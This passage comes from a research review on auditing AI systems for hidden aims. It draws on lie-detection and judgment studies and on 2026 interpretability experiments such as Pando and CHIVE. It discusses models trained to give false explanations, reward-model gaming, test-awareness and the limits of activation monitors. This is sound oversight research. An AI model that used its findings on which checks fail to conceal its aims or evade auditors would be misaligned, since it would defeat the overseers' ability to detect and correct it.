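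Predictability had almost no correlation with matching (−0.01) or consistency (0.08), so people handled noisy cues about as well as reliable ones. In the field studies, however, judges were more consistent when the cues were more predictive, with a correlation of 0.52 across 45 tasks. If that holds for audits, a weak interpretability tool would both limit what anyone could conclude from it and make verdicts less consistent.

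### Many cues and unequal cues

The 2007 averages for different kinds of task show where judges have the most trouble:

| Kind of task | Achievement (r_a) | Matching (G) | Consistency (R_s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Uncorrelated cues | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Highly correlated cues | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
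| Cues that matter equally | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Each cue outweighs all lesser cues combined | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Novice judges | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Expert judges | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

With more than three cues, perfect weights would raise achievement to about 0.64 and perfect consistency only to about 0.56, again leaving C aside. As the number of cues grows, wrong weights become a bigger problem than inconsistency.

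An auditor given many internal readings is in this position or a worse one, since a natural-language autoencoder can produce a reading for each of the thousands of tokens in a long response. The table's top category starts at four cues, so nobody can extrapolate from it to hundreds. But Karelaia and Hogarth also note that several studies found experts using surprisingly little of the information available to them. An auditor who can attend to only a handful of cues may well choose the transcripts, which are easier to read. This would look like a preference for outputs even if the cause was the number of readings. Researchers could test this by giving some auditors fifty readings and others a three-line summary of the same fifty, then comparing how much weight each group gives the internal evidence.

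Tasks with many cues also tend to have correlated cues, but even after controlling for the number of cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found worse matching when cues were correlated. This is surprising, because the same faulty weights produce a higher G when cues correlate. The judges in those tasks probably had worse weights.

The row for unequal cues is perhaps the most relevant to hidden aims. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that people approach a task with a simplified picture of it, and weighting cues equally is a good default in many situations. But if one internal reading should outweigh a hundred clean transcripts, an auditor who weights every item equally would give the reading too little weight.

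Expertise does not clearly help. Experts' matching is low in the table partly because their tasks were harder. Once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for this, experts and novices matched about equally well, and the only difference was that experts were more consistent. If auditors are similar, an experienced one will be easier to predict than a beginner but may weight internal readings just as poorly.

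One result favours letting auditors interpret raw material themselves. Among tasks with more than three cues, achievement was 0.62 when judges had to work out the cue values and 0.46 when researchers supplied them. Matching was also better (0.80 against 0.67), though consistency was worse (0.75 against 0.83). However, judges worked out the cue values in only 27 tasks, and the advantage may depend on familiar material, since people have long practice at forming impressions of a person or a landscape but almost none at interpreting a model's activations.

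### Why people are bad at catching lies

Lie detection is the nearest human counterpart to auditing a model that conceals something. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combines results from 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail*, used the lens model to test two explanations for why people often fail to detect lies. People may rely on the wrong cues, such as averted eyes (low matching, in lens-model terms), or liars may give away too little for anyone to detect (low predictability). They ran four meta-analyses, each pooling results from many earlier studies.

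The first looked at which behaviours lead people to suspect a lie, covering 66 cues in 153 samples of speakers. Seeming incompetent had the strongest correlation with being judged deceptive (0.59), and seeming ambivalent also had a strong one (0.49). The correlation for eye contact was weak (−0.15). Yet when researchers asked people in 58 countries how to tell a liar, gaze was the most common answer in 51 of them. Here too, people were wrong about what they rely on.

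The second meta-analysis compared those correlations with earlier data on how liars actually behave. Across 57 cues, the two sets of correlations correlated at 0.59, so people generally gave more weight to the more valid cues. But they treated the cues as far more informative than they were. The average strength of a cue's relationship was 0.25 with judgments of deception and 0.09 with actual deception. The difference was statistically significant for 22 cues, all of which were more strongly related to the judgments. When Hartwig and Bond scaled down people's reliance on all cues by the same factor, only the difference for arm movements remained significant.

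Comparing different sets of studies is risky, so the third meta-analysis used only the 25 samples in which researchers had measured both cue validity and cue utilization. The average correlation between the two was 0.72, although individual correlations ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were more accurate in samples with higher correlations.

The fourth put the whole lens model equation together. Hartwig and Bond found 59 analyses that predicted actual deception from several cues and 30 that predicted judgments of deception. The typical correlations were 0.36 and 0.63. With an average accuracy of 0.21 from Bond and DePaulo's data, this gives

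0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × G

so G is about 0.93. Perfect weights would only raise accuracy to 0.23. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.33, and no judge using those cues in a weighted sum could do better than 0.36. The average predictability in Karelaia and Hogarth's review was more than twice as high. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and that lie detection fails mainly because the cues are weak.

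The figure of 0.93 for G may be too high. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from three averages that came from different studies, and they assumed that C was 0. In a footnote, they use a range for C from other lens-model research, which lowers G to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect weights would only raise accuracy from 0.21 to about 0.27, so the main conclusion still holds. Some of the studies also scored each speaker by the percentage of listeners who suspected a lie. Pooling listeners averages out their individual differences, so a single judge may weight the cues less well than the group does.

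Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, makes the more basic criticism that there are hardly any stable cues to deception for people to match. Liars' voices were 2.26 standard deviations higher in pitch than truth-tellers' in a 1981 meta-analysis, but only 0.21 higher in one from 2003, which had more data. Other cues weakened in the same way. Individual studies still report strong cues, with an average multiple correlation of 0.52 in a 2014 review by Hartwig and Bond, but which cues are strong usually changes from one study to the next. Levine blames overfitting, in which researchers choose the weights that best fit one set of statements and do not test them on another.

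A cue to lying in some statements can even be a sign of honesty in others. In a 2005 experiment, Levine and colleagues chose four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, but three of them were signs of honesty in the experiment's statements. The statements came from two speakers, who differed from each other much more than either speaker's lies differed from that speaker's truths.

Levine also objects that lens-model approaches treat cues as independent, when people respond to a speaker's whole demeanour. This objection is fair for Hartwig and Bond's first three meta-analyses, which take cues one at a time, but matters less for the fourth, which uses regressions with several cues. Levine's point about instability is harder to answer. If cues reverse from speaker to speaker, good matching on average can hide many cases where people are misled, and the range from −0.68 to 0.97 in the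 third meta-analysis appears to show this. Levine nevertheless agrees with Hartwig and Bond that behaviour is a poor guide to whether someone is lying.

### What carries over to a deceptive AI system

The main problem may be that a model's outputs contain only weak cues to deception, as with human liars. If a model has learned to conceal an aim in everything it writes, overseers will gain little from judging its outputs better.

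Hartwig and Bond advise people trying to catch liars to make them behave more differently from truth-tellers. In one experiment they describe, people had to tell their story in reverse order, which is harder for liars, and judges caught more of the liars. In another, interviewers knew that a suspect's fingerprints were on a briefcase. When they revealed this at the start, both liars and truth-tellers had a plausible explanation. When they withheld it and asked whether the suspect had seen or touched a briefcase, many liars contradicted the evidence. Levine describes an airport trial in which agents who looked for suspicious signs caught 3% of mock passengers, while agents who questioned people about what they said caught two thirds.

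An auditor who questions a system because of an internal reading could withhold the reading, as with the fingerprints, and see whether the answer conflicts with it. A false denial is better evidence than either the reading or an ordinary transcript alone. But a wrong reading would make an honest answer look like a lie.

Levine's results on instability suggest that a cue validated on a few models may not hold for others. A phrase in the readings that indicates a hidden aim in one model may be harmless in another, just as a high-pitched voice may be normal for a particular speaker.

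The high matching is the finding least likely to carry over to overseers. Hartwig and Bond speculate that people learn what lies are like from a lifetime of hearing true statements and occasionally discovering false ones. Nobody has had that experience with activation readings. People may also misapply what they have learned to a model's outputs. They are suspicious of speakers who seem incompetent or ambivalent, but a language model can write fluently and confidently whether or not it is hiding something, so a deceptive model could seem honest to them.

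The lie-detection studies also cannot show which kind of evidence people prefer, because the judges had only output evidence. They saw and heard the speakers but had no evidence comparable to a reading of the speakers' internal states.

### Financial auditors

Financial auditors also judge things they cannot observe directly, and researchers have studied their judgment for decades. In a 1974 experiment, Robert Ashton asked practising auditors to rate a company's payroll controls from short lists of yes-or-no facts. The auditors agreed fairly well with each other and gave the most weight to whether the company divided payroll duties among different people. Most studies of this kind have no independent measure of how good the controls are, so researchers cannot tell from them whether auditors use the right cues.

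In 1992 Karl Hackenbrack reported that financial auditors made less extreme judgments of fraud risk when they received irrelevant facts about the client along with the relevant ones. Psychologists call this the dilution effect. An ideal judge would ignore the irrelevant facts, but people seem to give relevant facts less weight when irrelevant ones accompany them. If overseers do the same, a reading about "known reward model biases" would influence them less when it arrives among forty readings about recipe formats. An experiment that shows overseers only the most revealing readings would then overestimate how much those readings influence a real audit.

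Financial auditors respond to the source of evidence as well as its content. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about a fictional insurance company. The company's management had set aside $560 million for claims, but the audit firm's specialist estimated that it needed $588 million. Some auditors read that the specialist was a group of human experts, and others that it was the firm's AI system. The specialist's memo briefly outlined its assumptions, and some versions also described the specific factors behind its forecast. Each auditor then proposed an adjustment to the company's figure.

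| Source of the estimate | Brief memo | Detailed memo |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $19.2 million | $15.7 million |
| AI system | $12.8 million | $16.7 million |

With the brief memo, the managers moved 69% of the way to the human specialists' figure but only 46% of the way to the AI system's, although the estimates were identical. An earlier experiment by Commerford and other colleagues had also found that AI estimates received less weight than human ones. With the detailed memo, the gap disappeared. The managers rated the AI system slightly higher than the human specialists as a source their firm approved of, so they did not regard it as unofficial.

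The discount with the brief memo is reasonably well supported, but the effect of adding detail is less certain. Neither the rise for the AI system nor the fall for the human experts was significant at the 5% level, even on a one-sided test, and the evidence for an effect is the overall pattern of the four averages. The task also had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the managers trusted the AI system too little or the human experts too much. The managers took part before ChatGPT existed, when few of them would have used an AI system at work, and attitudes may well have changed since.

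For AI oversight, the experiment suggests that a bare score from an interpretability tool will influence overseers less than the same conclusion with specific reasons. It does not imply that overseers will prefer outputs to internal readings just because a machine produced the readings, since a machine produced the outputs too. Overseers would be more likely to discount a tool's reading for coming from a machine when it contradicts a human colleague who has read the transcripts.

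### Operators with automated aids

Pilots and other operators often have to combine what they see with information from an instrument. In Pritchett and Hansman's (1996) *Experimental Study of Collision Detection Schema Used by Pilots During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, 19 people, eight of them pilots and the rest students, watched a simulated landing beside another aircraft and pressed a button if it seemed to be turning towards them. The best rule uses both the distance to the other aircraft and how quickly the gap is closing, but the participants seemed to react only to how far the aircraft had strayed sideways from its path.

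Pritchett and Hansman tried to change this by adding information to the display. Some versions showed the other aircraft's heading, and others also projected its position 15 seconds ahead. Participants reacted sooner with the new displays, but they still relied on sideways deviation and acted when it was smaller. The reduction in near misses was not statistically significant. Participants reacted fastest with a projection based on noisy measurements, which also produced the most false alarms.

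An auditor could respond to internal readings in the same way, becoming quicker to suspect a system while still judging it by its transcripts. The auditor would flag a larger share of systems, so the readings would seem to have influenced the verdicts, but which systems the auditor flagged would still depend on their outputs. Giving the auditor sham readings would reveal this, because they would raise suspicion as much as genuine ones.

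How much users like a display is also a poor guide to its value. In an earlier experiment that Pritchett and Hansman summarize, airline pilots rated a combination of enhanced displays 11 times better than the standard one. But they had more near misses with the enhanced displays and followed the automatic system's instructions less often. Some said that a new marker showing the other aircraft's proper path freed them from monitoring its closing speed, the cue they most needed.

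Making information conspicuous may work better than just adding it. In *Cockpit displays of traffic information and pilot bias in time-to-contact judgments*, Pankok and Kaber (2014) asked 14 pilots to pick the most dangerous of several aircraft. Pilots tend to choose the nearest one even if a faster one will arrive first. Blinking or colour changes on the display reduced this bias.

#### Comparing the operator with the aid

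The ordinary lens model has one judge and one truth. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, used a version with any number of judges, called the n-system lens model, to reanalyse an experiment on aircraft collisions. Each person and each candidate alerting algorithm gets its own regression on the same cues. The agreement between any two of them, A and B, then has the same form as achievement:

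r_AB = G_AB·R_A·R_B + C_AB·√((1 − R_A²)(1 − R_B²))

Here R_A and R_B measure how well the cues predict the judgments of A and B, and G_AB measures how similar their weights are in effect. The reanalysis reproduced the main effects the original researchers found and also identified which information people relied on and where their judgments differed from the algorithms'. Bisantz and Pritchett point out that such an analysis can predict when a person will disagree with an automated system and perhaps ignore it.

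For example, suppose an automated monitor judges the same AI systems as the auditor in the earlier worked example. The auditor gives the output cue a weight of 0.7 and the internal reading 0.1, while the monitor gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The cues are uncorrelated and every C is 0. The monitor's achievement is then 0.51 and the auditor's is 0.27, but their judgments correlate at only 0.15. To the auditor, the monitor would seem to raise alarms almost at random. An auditor who judged the monitor by how often it agreed with them would reject it, even though it is more accurate.

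Telling people how the automation works may reduce such conflicts. In *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett found that showing people information about an automated system's judgment strategy affected how they disagreed and compromised with it. People who were more accurate on their own could also predict the system better.

#### Using one source at a time

Because regression weights are averages over many cases, they cannot show whether someone combines an aid with their own observations on any single case. Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid*, used reaction times to find out. Participants made quick judgments about length with help from an aid that was usually right. This kind of experiment makes each source either easy (H) or hard (L) to read and compares how long people take in the four combinations. If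 S(t) is the share of trials still unanswered after time t, and the first letter refers to the aid and the second to the line, the comparison is

[S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)]

If a person consults only one source on each trial, a hard-to-read aid slows the trials on which they consult the aid, and a hard-to-read line slows the others. The two delays never occur on the same trial, so the result is zero at every t. If the person always works through both sources in turn, the delays add up, and the result first falls below zero and then rises above it as t increases.

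In every condition, the reaction times were consistent with participants stopping after one source, even when they had incentives for good performance or the aid made mistakes early in training. But in a logistic regression on the answers, both the aid and the line appeared to influence participants over the whole set of trials. Kneeland and Houpt suggest that participants may have switched between the two.

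These judgments were made under time pressure, whereas an auditor with several days can easily look at both transcripts and readings. The auditor may still not combine them, and cases where the two conflict could show whether that happens. An auditor who switched between the two kinds of evidence would give ratings clustered near the two ends of the scale, while one who combined them would give ratings in between.

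## Does interpretability evidence tell an overseer anything the outputs do not?

People fail to catch liars mainly because liars give away so little. Interpretability tools could give overseers of AI systems stronger cues, but experiments from 2026 suggest that current tools often add little to what a careful reader can get from the transcript. Because the readers in these experiments were language models, the results are evidence about how informative the tools' output is, not about how much weight a person would give it.

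### Why accurate readings may add nothing

An overseer nearly always has the transcript already, so an internal reading is valuable only for what it adds to the transcript, which is called its incremental validity. Suppose an auditor would reach the right verdict on 90 of 100 systems from the transcripts alone, and also on 90 from the readings alone. If both lead to errors on the same ten systems, the readings add nothing, despite being 90% accurate. If the errors don't overlap, the two verdicts differ on 20 systems, and the auditor at least knows which 20 to investigate further.

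Many tests of interpretability tools measure only accuracy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether readings from natural-language autoencoders reveal facts such as a user's occupation, and found that scores rose during training. But they note that a language model given the full input would probably also score well on all of these tests. The tests can therefore show that one version of the tool is better than another, but not that an overseer needs the tool.

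Comparing auditors with and without a tool can also mislead. If only the auditor with the tool finds a hidden aim, the tool may have revealed something that the outputs did not contain, or it may have prompted the auditor to ask the model a better question, which anyone could have asked. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder. They point out that benchmarks such as AuditBench, which don't limit the auditor's questions, make it hard to isolate the signal from the model's internals. If the tool only prompts better questions, a list of good questions might work as well with less effort.

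### An upper limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues' Proposition 1 limits how much internal evidence can improve predictions of a model's yes-or-no answers:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it.
- D is the transcript of questions and answers that the overseer has already seen.
- V is the model's own explanation of its answers.
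- W is the output of the interpretability tool.
- Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has X and the evidence in the brackets.
- I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the conditional mutual information between the answer and the tool's output. It measures how much learning W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X.

The proof considers the best predictor, which always picks the more probable answer. If the probability of a yes is p, it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. Seeing W changes p, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in terms of the amount of information in W.

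The unit of information here is the nat, and complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer is 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.005 nats, the limit on the gain is √0.0025, or five percentage points. If it adds 0.02 nats, the limit is ten points, and if it adds none, even a perfect predictor gains nothing.

The actual gain in accuracy can be far below the limit. Suppose the transcript makes a yes 90% likely, and the reading changes this to either 85% or 95%, equally often. The reading contains about 0.014 nats of information, which would allow a gain of up to 8.5 percentage points. But yes is still the best guess in both cases, so the reading improves the predictor's confidence estimates but not its accuracy.

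The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A tired overseer who misses information in the transcript could gain more than the limit from a tool that just summarizes it. In experiments with real predictors, human or artificial, help with reading the outputs can therefore look like new information from the internals.

### Models with planted rules

Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark, also called Pando, to separate the two. They trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each input listed ten fields, such as a car's brand and price, and each model followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of them.

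One third of the models were trained to give the true reason for each decision, one third were trained to give a confident but false reason based on irrelevant fields, and one third were not trained to explain their decisions. In an example about policy violations, the true rule depends on low oversight, disabled logging and a high risk score, but the misleading explanation cites an unauthorized user, a complex request and a low trust score.

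In each audit, an AI predictor saw ten inputs with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from them, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. Some predictors also saw one more kind of evidence about those ten inputs. One kind was the model's explanation, which the researchers elicited by starting its reply with its decision and the word "because" and letting it continue. Gradient attribution measured how sensitive the decision was to each field of the input. Relevance patching modified that calculation to trace each field's contribution back through the network. The sparse autoencoder supplied labels for the internal features most relevant to the decision.

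| Evidence added to the ten examples | No training in explanation | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Elicited explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Each figure has a 90% interval of about two points either way. Asking the model was the best method when its explanations were true, but worse than not asking when they were false. Relevance patching gave almost the same accuracy in all three conditions. This consistency is valuable to an overseer, who usually doesn't know whether a model's explanations are honest. Sparse autoencoders did not help in any condition. Neither did circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence each other, or the logit lens, which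 shows the words an intermediate activation would produce if the model stopped there.

The predictors that used interpretability tools did not see the elicited explanation, so the table doesn't show how much relevance patching would add for an overseer who already has a faithful explanation, which is the comparison in Proposition 1.

Part of the gain may also come from a weak baseline. Zhong and colleagues included a simple program that sampled many decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote. It used no internal evidence, but scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. With misleading explanations, it scored almost as high as relevance patching. The program's design relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which no real auditor would know. Still, its scores show that GPT-5.1 could have inferred more from the outputs than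 it did.

Relevance patching has a clearer advantage in identifying which fields matter. The researchers scored this with F1, which is high only if the predictor names most of the relevant fields and few irrelevant ones. For models without explanation training, F1 was 61.6% for the baseline, 68.0% for the voting program and 78.4% for relevance patching. Accuracy rose by less because the predictor also had to work out the exact thresholds, such as the price above which the model rejects a car.

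Internal evidence helped most when few outputs were available. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching beat the baseline by about ten points in the conditions without faithful explanations. The gap narrowed as the number of examples grew, so an auditor with thousands of transcripts might gain much less from internal evidence than one investigating a rare behaviour.

### What a field is and whether it matters

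Zhong and colleagues also examined the readings without a predictor. For 80 of the car-buying models, they calculated how strongly each method's readings pointed to each of five fields, then tested what explained the differences in these scores.

With the logit lens, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variance in scores, and whether that field was part of the model's rule explained only another 2%. A method like this might give "brand" a high score in every model, including those that ignore the brand. With relevance patching, which field it was explained 3% of the variance, and whether it was part of the rule explained another 56%. With ordinary gradients, these figures were 5% and 19%.

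An accurate reading can therefore still mislead an overseer about what influenced a decision. A model has to represent a car's brand to read the description, even if the brand has no effect on its decision. An overseer who sees "brand" among the active features may reasonably think it influenced the decision, because the reading does not distinguish information the model used from information it only represented.

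Pando is a favourable setting for interpretability in some ways, because the fields have names, each rule is simple, and the answer is always among ten candidates. But its models are tiny compared with the ones overseers worry about, and their hidden rules come from deliberate training.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation readers on naturally occurring behaviour. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them taken from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for surprising behaviour that appears in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then investigates the cause by editing the prompt and collecting new responses. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support its explanation.

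In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code that included a function returning random numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not describe what they did. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 responses.

Each experiment shows whether an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points, so it provides a question with a known answer. The researchers kept edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points as true cases and edits that had changed it by at most 15 points as false cases. The false cases were plausible because the investigator had thought them worth testing.

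An AI predictor then received the transcript, a description of the behaviour, how often the behaviour usually occurred, and the proposed edit. It estimated the probability that the edit would matter. Some predictors could also query an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. These predictors could read the model's activations but not change them or run the edit, since that would have revealed the answer.

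The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
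| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also found no improvement when they repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, with Claude as the predictor.

#### The readings changed answers anyway

Claude changed between 8% and 16% of its yes-or-no answers when given the tools, depending on the tool and the type of claim. With the natural-language autoencoder, more than four fifths of these changes were from predicting that the edit would have an effect to predicting that it would not. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not. The published percentages imply that the readings corrected roughly 70 answers and made roughly 100 correct answers wrong.

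As with Pritchett and Hansman's pilots, the new information mostly changed how readily the judge gave one of the two answers.

Some individual readings helped the predictor. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would give the same explanation without the surrounding code. The readings at every point in the explanation referred to preventing optimization, and none referred to the surrounding code. The predictor correctly inferred that Gemma had memorized the association and raised its probability that Gemma would repeat the explanation from 0.25 to 0.72.

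Other readings were misleading. In a task about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Without readings, the predictor used the name's position in the prompt and leaned towards the right answer, giving a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would make a difference. The readings described generating examples of famous streamers, which was plausible because xQc is one. With them, the predictor lowered the probability to 0.32.

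#### Topics without causes

The readings usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the autoencoder's readings for explicit statements that one caused the other. It found them for three of 479 claims whose edit changed the behaviour (0.6%). Searching the readings at every token, instead of only those the predictor had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%.

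Weaker hints were common. At least one reading supported the proposed cause in 47% of the cases where it was real and in 30% of the cases where it was not. On their own, the hints predicted whether the cause was real better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60. But the transcript alone achieved 0.77 on the same claims, and adding the hints raised this by only 0.001.

Pando's logit lens readings have a similar weakness, since they show what information a model represents but not how the model uses it. To understand why a model acted as it did, an overseer needs to know how it used that information. Relevance patching partly shows this because it traces the computation that leads to the answer. CHIVE tested only tools that read activations, so its results do not rule out that attribution would also help on its tasks.

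### Why the same tools find planted quirks

Karvonen and colleagues chose these three tools because each had helped auditors in earlier experiments on models with planted quirks. They attribute the difference to what an auditor has to look for. Training a model narrowly on one secret can make the secret appear in its activations even in unrelated conversations. If "moon" keeps appearing in readings of a conversation about cooking, an auditor can flag it as out of place without understanding how it affects the model.

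The cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the conversation. The word "xqc" was in the prompt, so it would not stand out in a reading. The auditor has to work out which of many ordinary features caused the behaviour, and a list of the features present isn't enough to determine that.

This makes it doubtful that experiments on planted quirks show how useful the tools would be in practice. The same doubt applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most direct test of auditing, in which AI auditors examined the model that puts chocolate in recipes to please a reward model. Auditors with a natural-language autoencoder found the cause of the behaviour more often than those with other methods. They could also do so without seeing the model's training data, which auditors in earlier work had needed. This is an advantage because an outside auditor may not have access to training data.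 But the phrase "reward model" does not belong in an ordinary recipe, so it would stand out just as "moon" does.

An aim that arose by accident might not be as easy to notice. That depends on whether the model represented it as a distinct idea in situations where it wasn't obviously relevant.

### Weak readings or weak readers?

A predictor may fail to improve with a tool because the readings contain nothing new or because it cannot use what they contain.

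Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools failed to help because the predictor was poor. They varied the number of tool calls and tokens per call, and the change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004. For short transcripts, they supplied the autoencoder's readings for every token at once, so that the predictor could not miss the important ones. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced a gain. When they ran Qwen3-8B with a visible reasoning trace, the tools did not help even on the claims where the transcript left the predictor unsure.

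Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours testing 78 ways of using the evidence in Pando. The best one was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching alone, and the agent found no new source of information. Their direct measurements are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a predictor. Scores based on gradients or relevance patching distinguished fields in the rule from fields outside it with an AUROC above 0.79, while scores from sparse autoencoders were no better than chance.

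A third possibility is that the activations contain the information but the tool does not put it into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found evidence of this in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, and a second run without the hint showed whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, could detect whether the hint had caused the answer. But the natural-language autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint. When knowing the right answer was not enough to guess the hint's role, readers could recover little about that role from the descriptions. An activation oracle and the logit lens did no better.

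Bazzani and Mossing were more pessimistic after a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their improved autoencoders did better on most tasks but no better at revealing whether a hint had influenced an answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe shows that activations contain some of this information, at least for simple hints in those two models. But an overseer could not easily use the probe as a general tool, because it needs labelled examples of the specific influence the overseer wants to detect.

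Denamganaï also measured how much detail a tool loses when it turns an activation into text. Readers had to pick the true description of a conversation from a set that included subtly false versions. Scores ran from 0% for chance-like performance to 100% for a perfect ranking. Language models that read the transcript scored 92% to 100%. Those that read the autoencoder's description scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, so they apparently preserved the topic but lost the details.

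No tool that reads activations could have done better than the transcript on that task, because the model computes its activations from the transcript and the tool computes its description from the activations. Neither step can add information about the conversation, though both can lose it. Such tools can add information only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle, such as whether the hint mattered. Poor performance on the easier task is still discouraging, because an overseer can't check the details on the harder one.

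A high reconstruction score would not show that readers learn the truth from the descriptions either. Denamganaï proves this with a thought experiment in which the two halves of an autoencoder consistently swap the meanings of words. If the verbalizer wrote "honest" for "deceptive" and the reconstructor reversed the swap, the rebuilt activation would be just as accurate, but a person reading the description would be misled. The experiments did not find that private codes of this kind explained the poor results. The proof shows only that developers have to test what readers learn from the descriptions because they cannot infer it from reconstruction accuracy.

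### Where readings have helped

In the best-documented successes, a reading suggested a cause and researchers then confirmed it in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the eventual language appeared in the readings long before the model used it, while other foreign languages almost never appeared. In one conversation, "Russian" appeared in the readings before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

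Karvonen and colleagues asked whether the readings had been necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses in each attempt. For every behaviour, each model included the right cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. So a good investigator might have thought of the faulty data without the readings. But the investigator would still have had to decide which guess to pursue, and the readings may have saved the researchers from checking the others. The researchers who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, which could have made the causes easier to guess.

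Researchers can also use readings to test a cause experimentally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number with a system prompt indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings that mentioned the reward, then used the reconstructor to turn the edited text back into activations. Adding the resulting difference to the model's activations at a single token made it give odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence of a cause than a reading alone, but CHIVE's predictors could not have obtained it because they had read-only access.

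Other readings are used to judge what a model believes, which no experiment can definitively establish. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, the readings suggested that Claude more often suspected it was being tested during safety and capability tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the scenarios more realistic. This held even for transcripts in which the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. We would expect this pattern if the readings tracked a real suspicion, but artificial scenarios also look artificial to anyone who reads them. Measuring the readings' incremental validity would therefore require comparing them with a careful reader's guess about what the model suspected, as well as with what the model wrote.

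Karvonen and colleagues think such readings can be valuable even though the tools failed their test. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were simple mistakes or odd choices, and a model might represent a more sophisticated aim, such as fooling a grader, more distinctly. But they add that claims about a model's beliefs often imply that those beliefs caused its behaviour. For example, if a reading suggests that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction, that is reassuring only if the model would have stopped without that belief. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools only as suggestive evidence.

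How much descriptions of a model's activations add also depends on which model reads them. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period in which someone wrote a book, or the native language of an essay's author. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of each question, it was more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report when asked directly. But the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the descriptions could add little.

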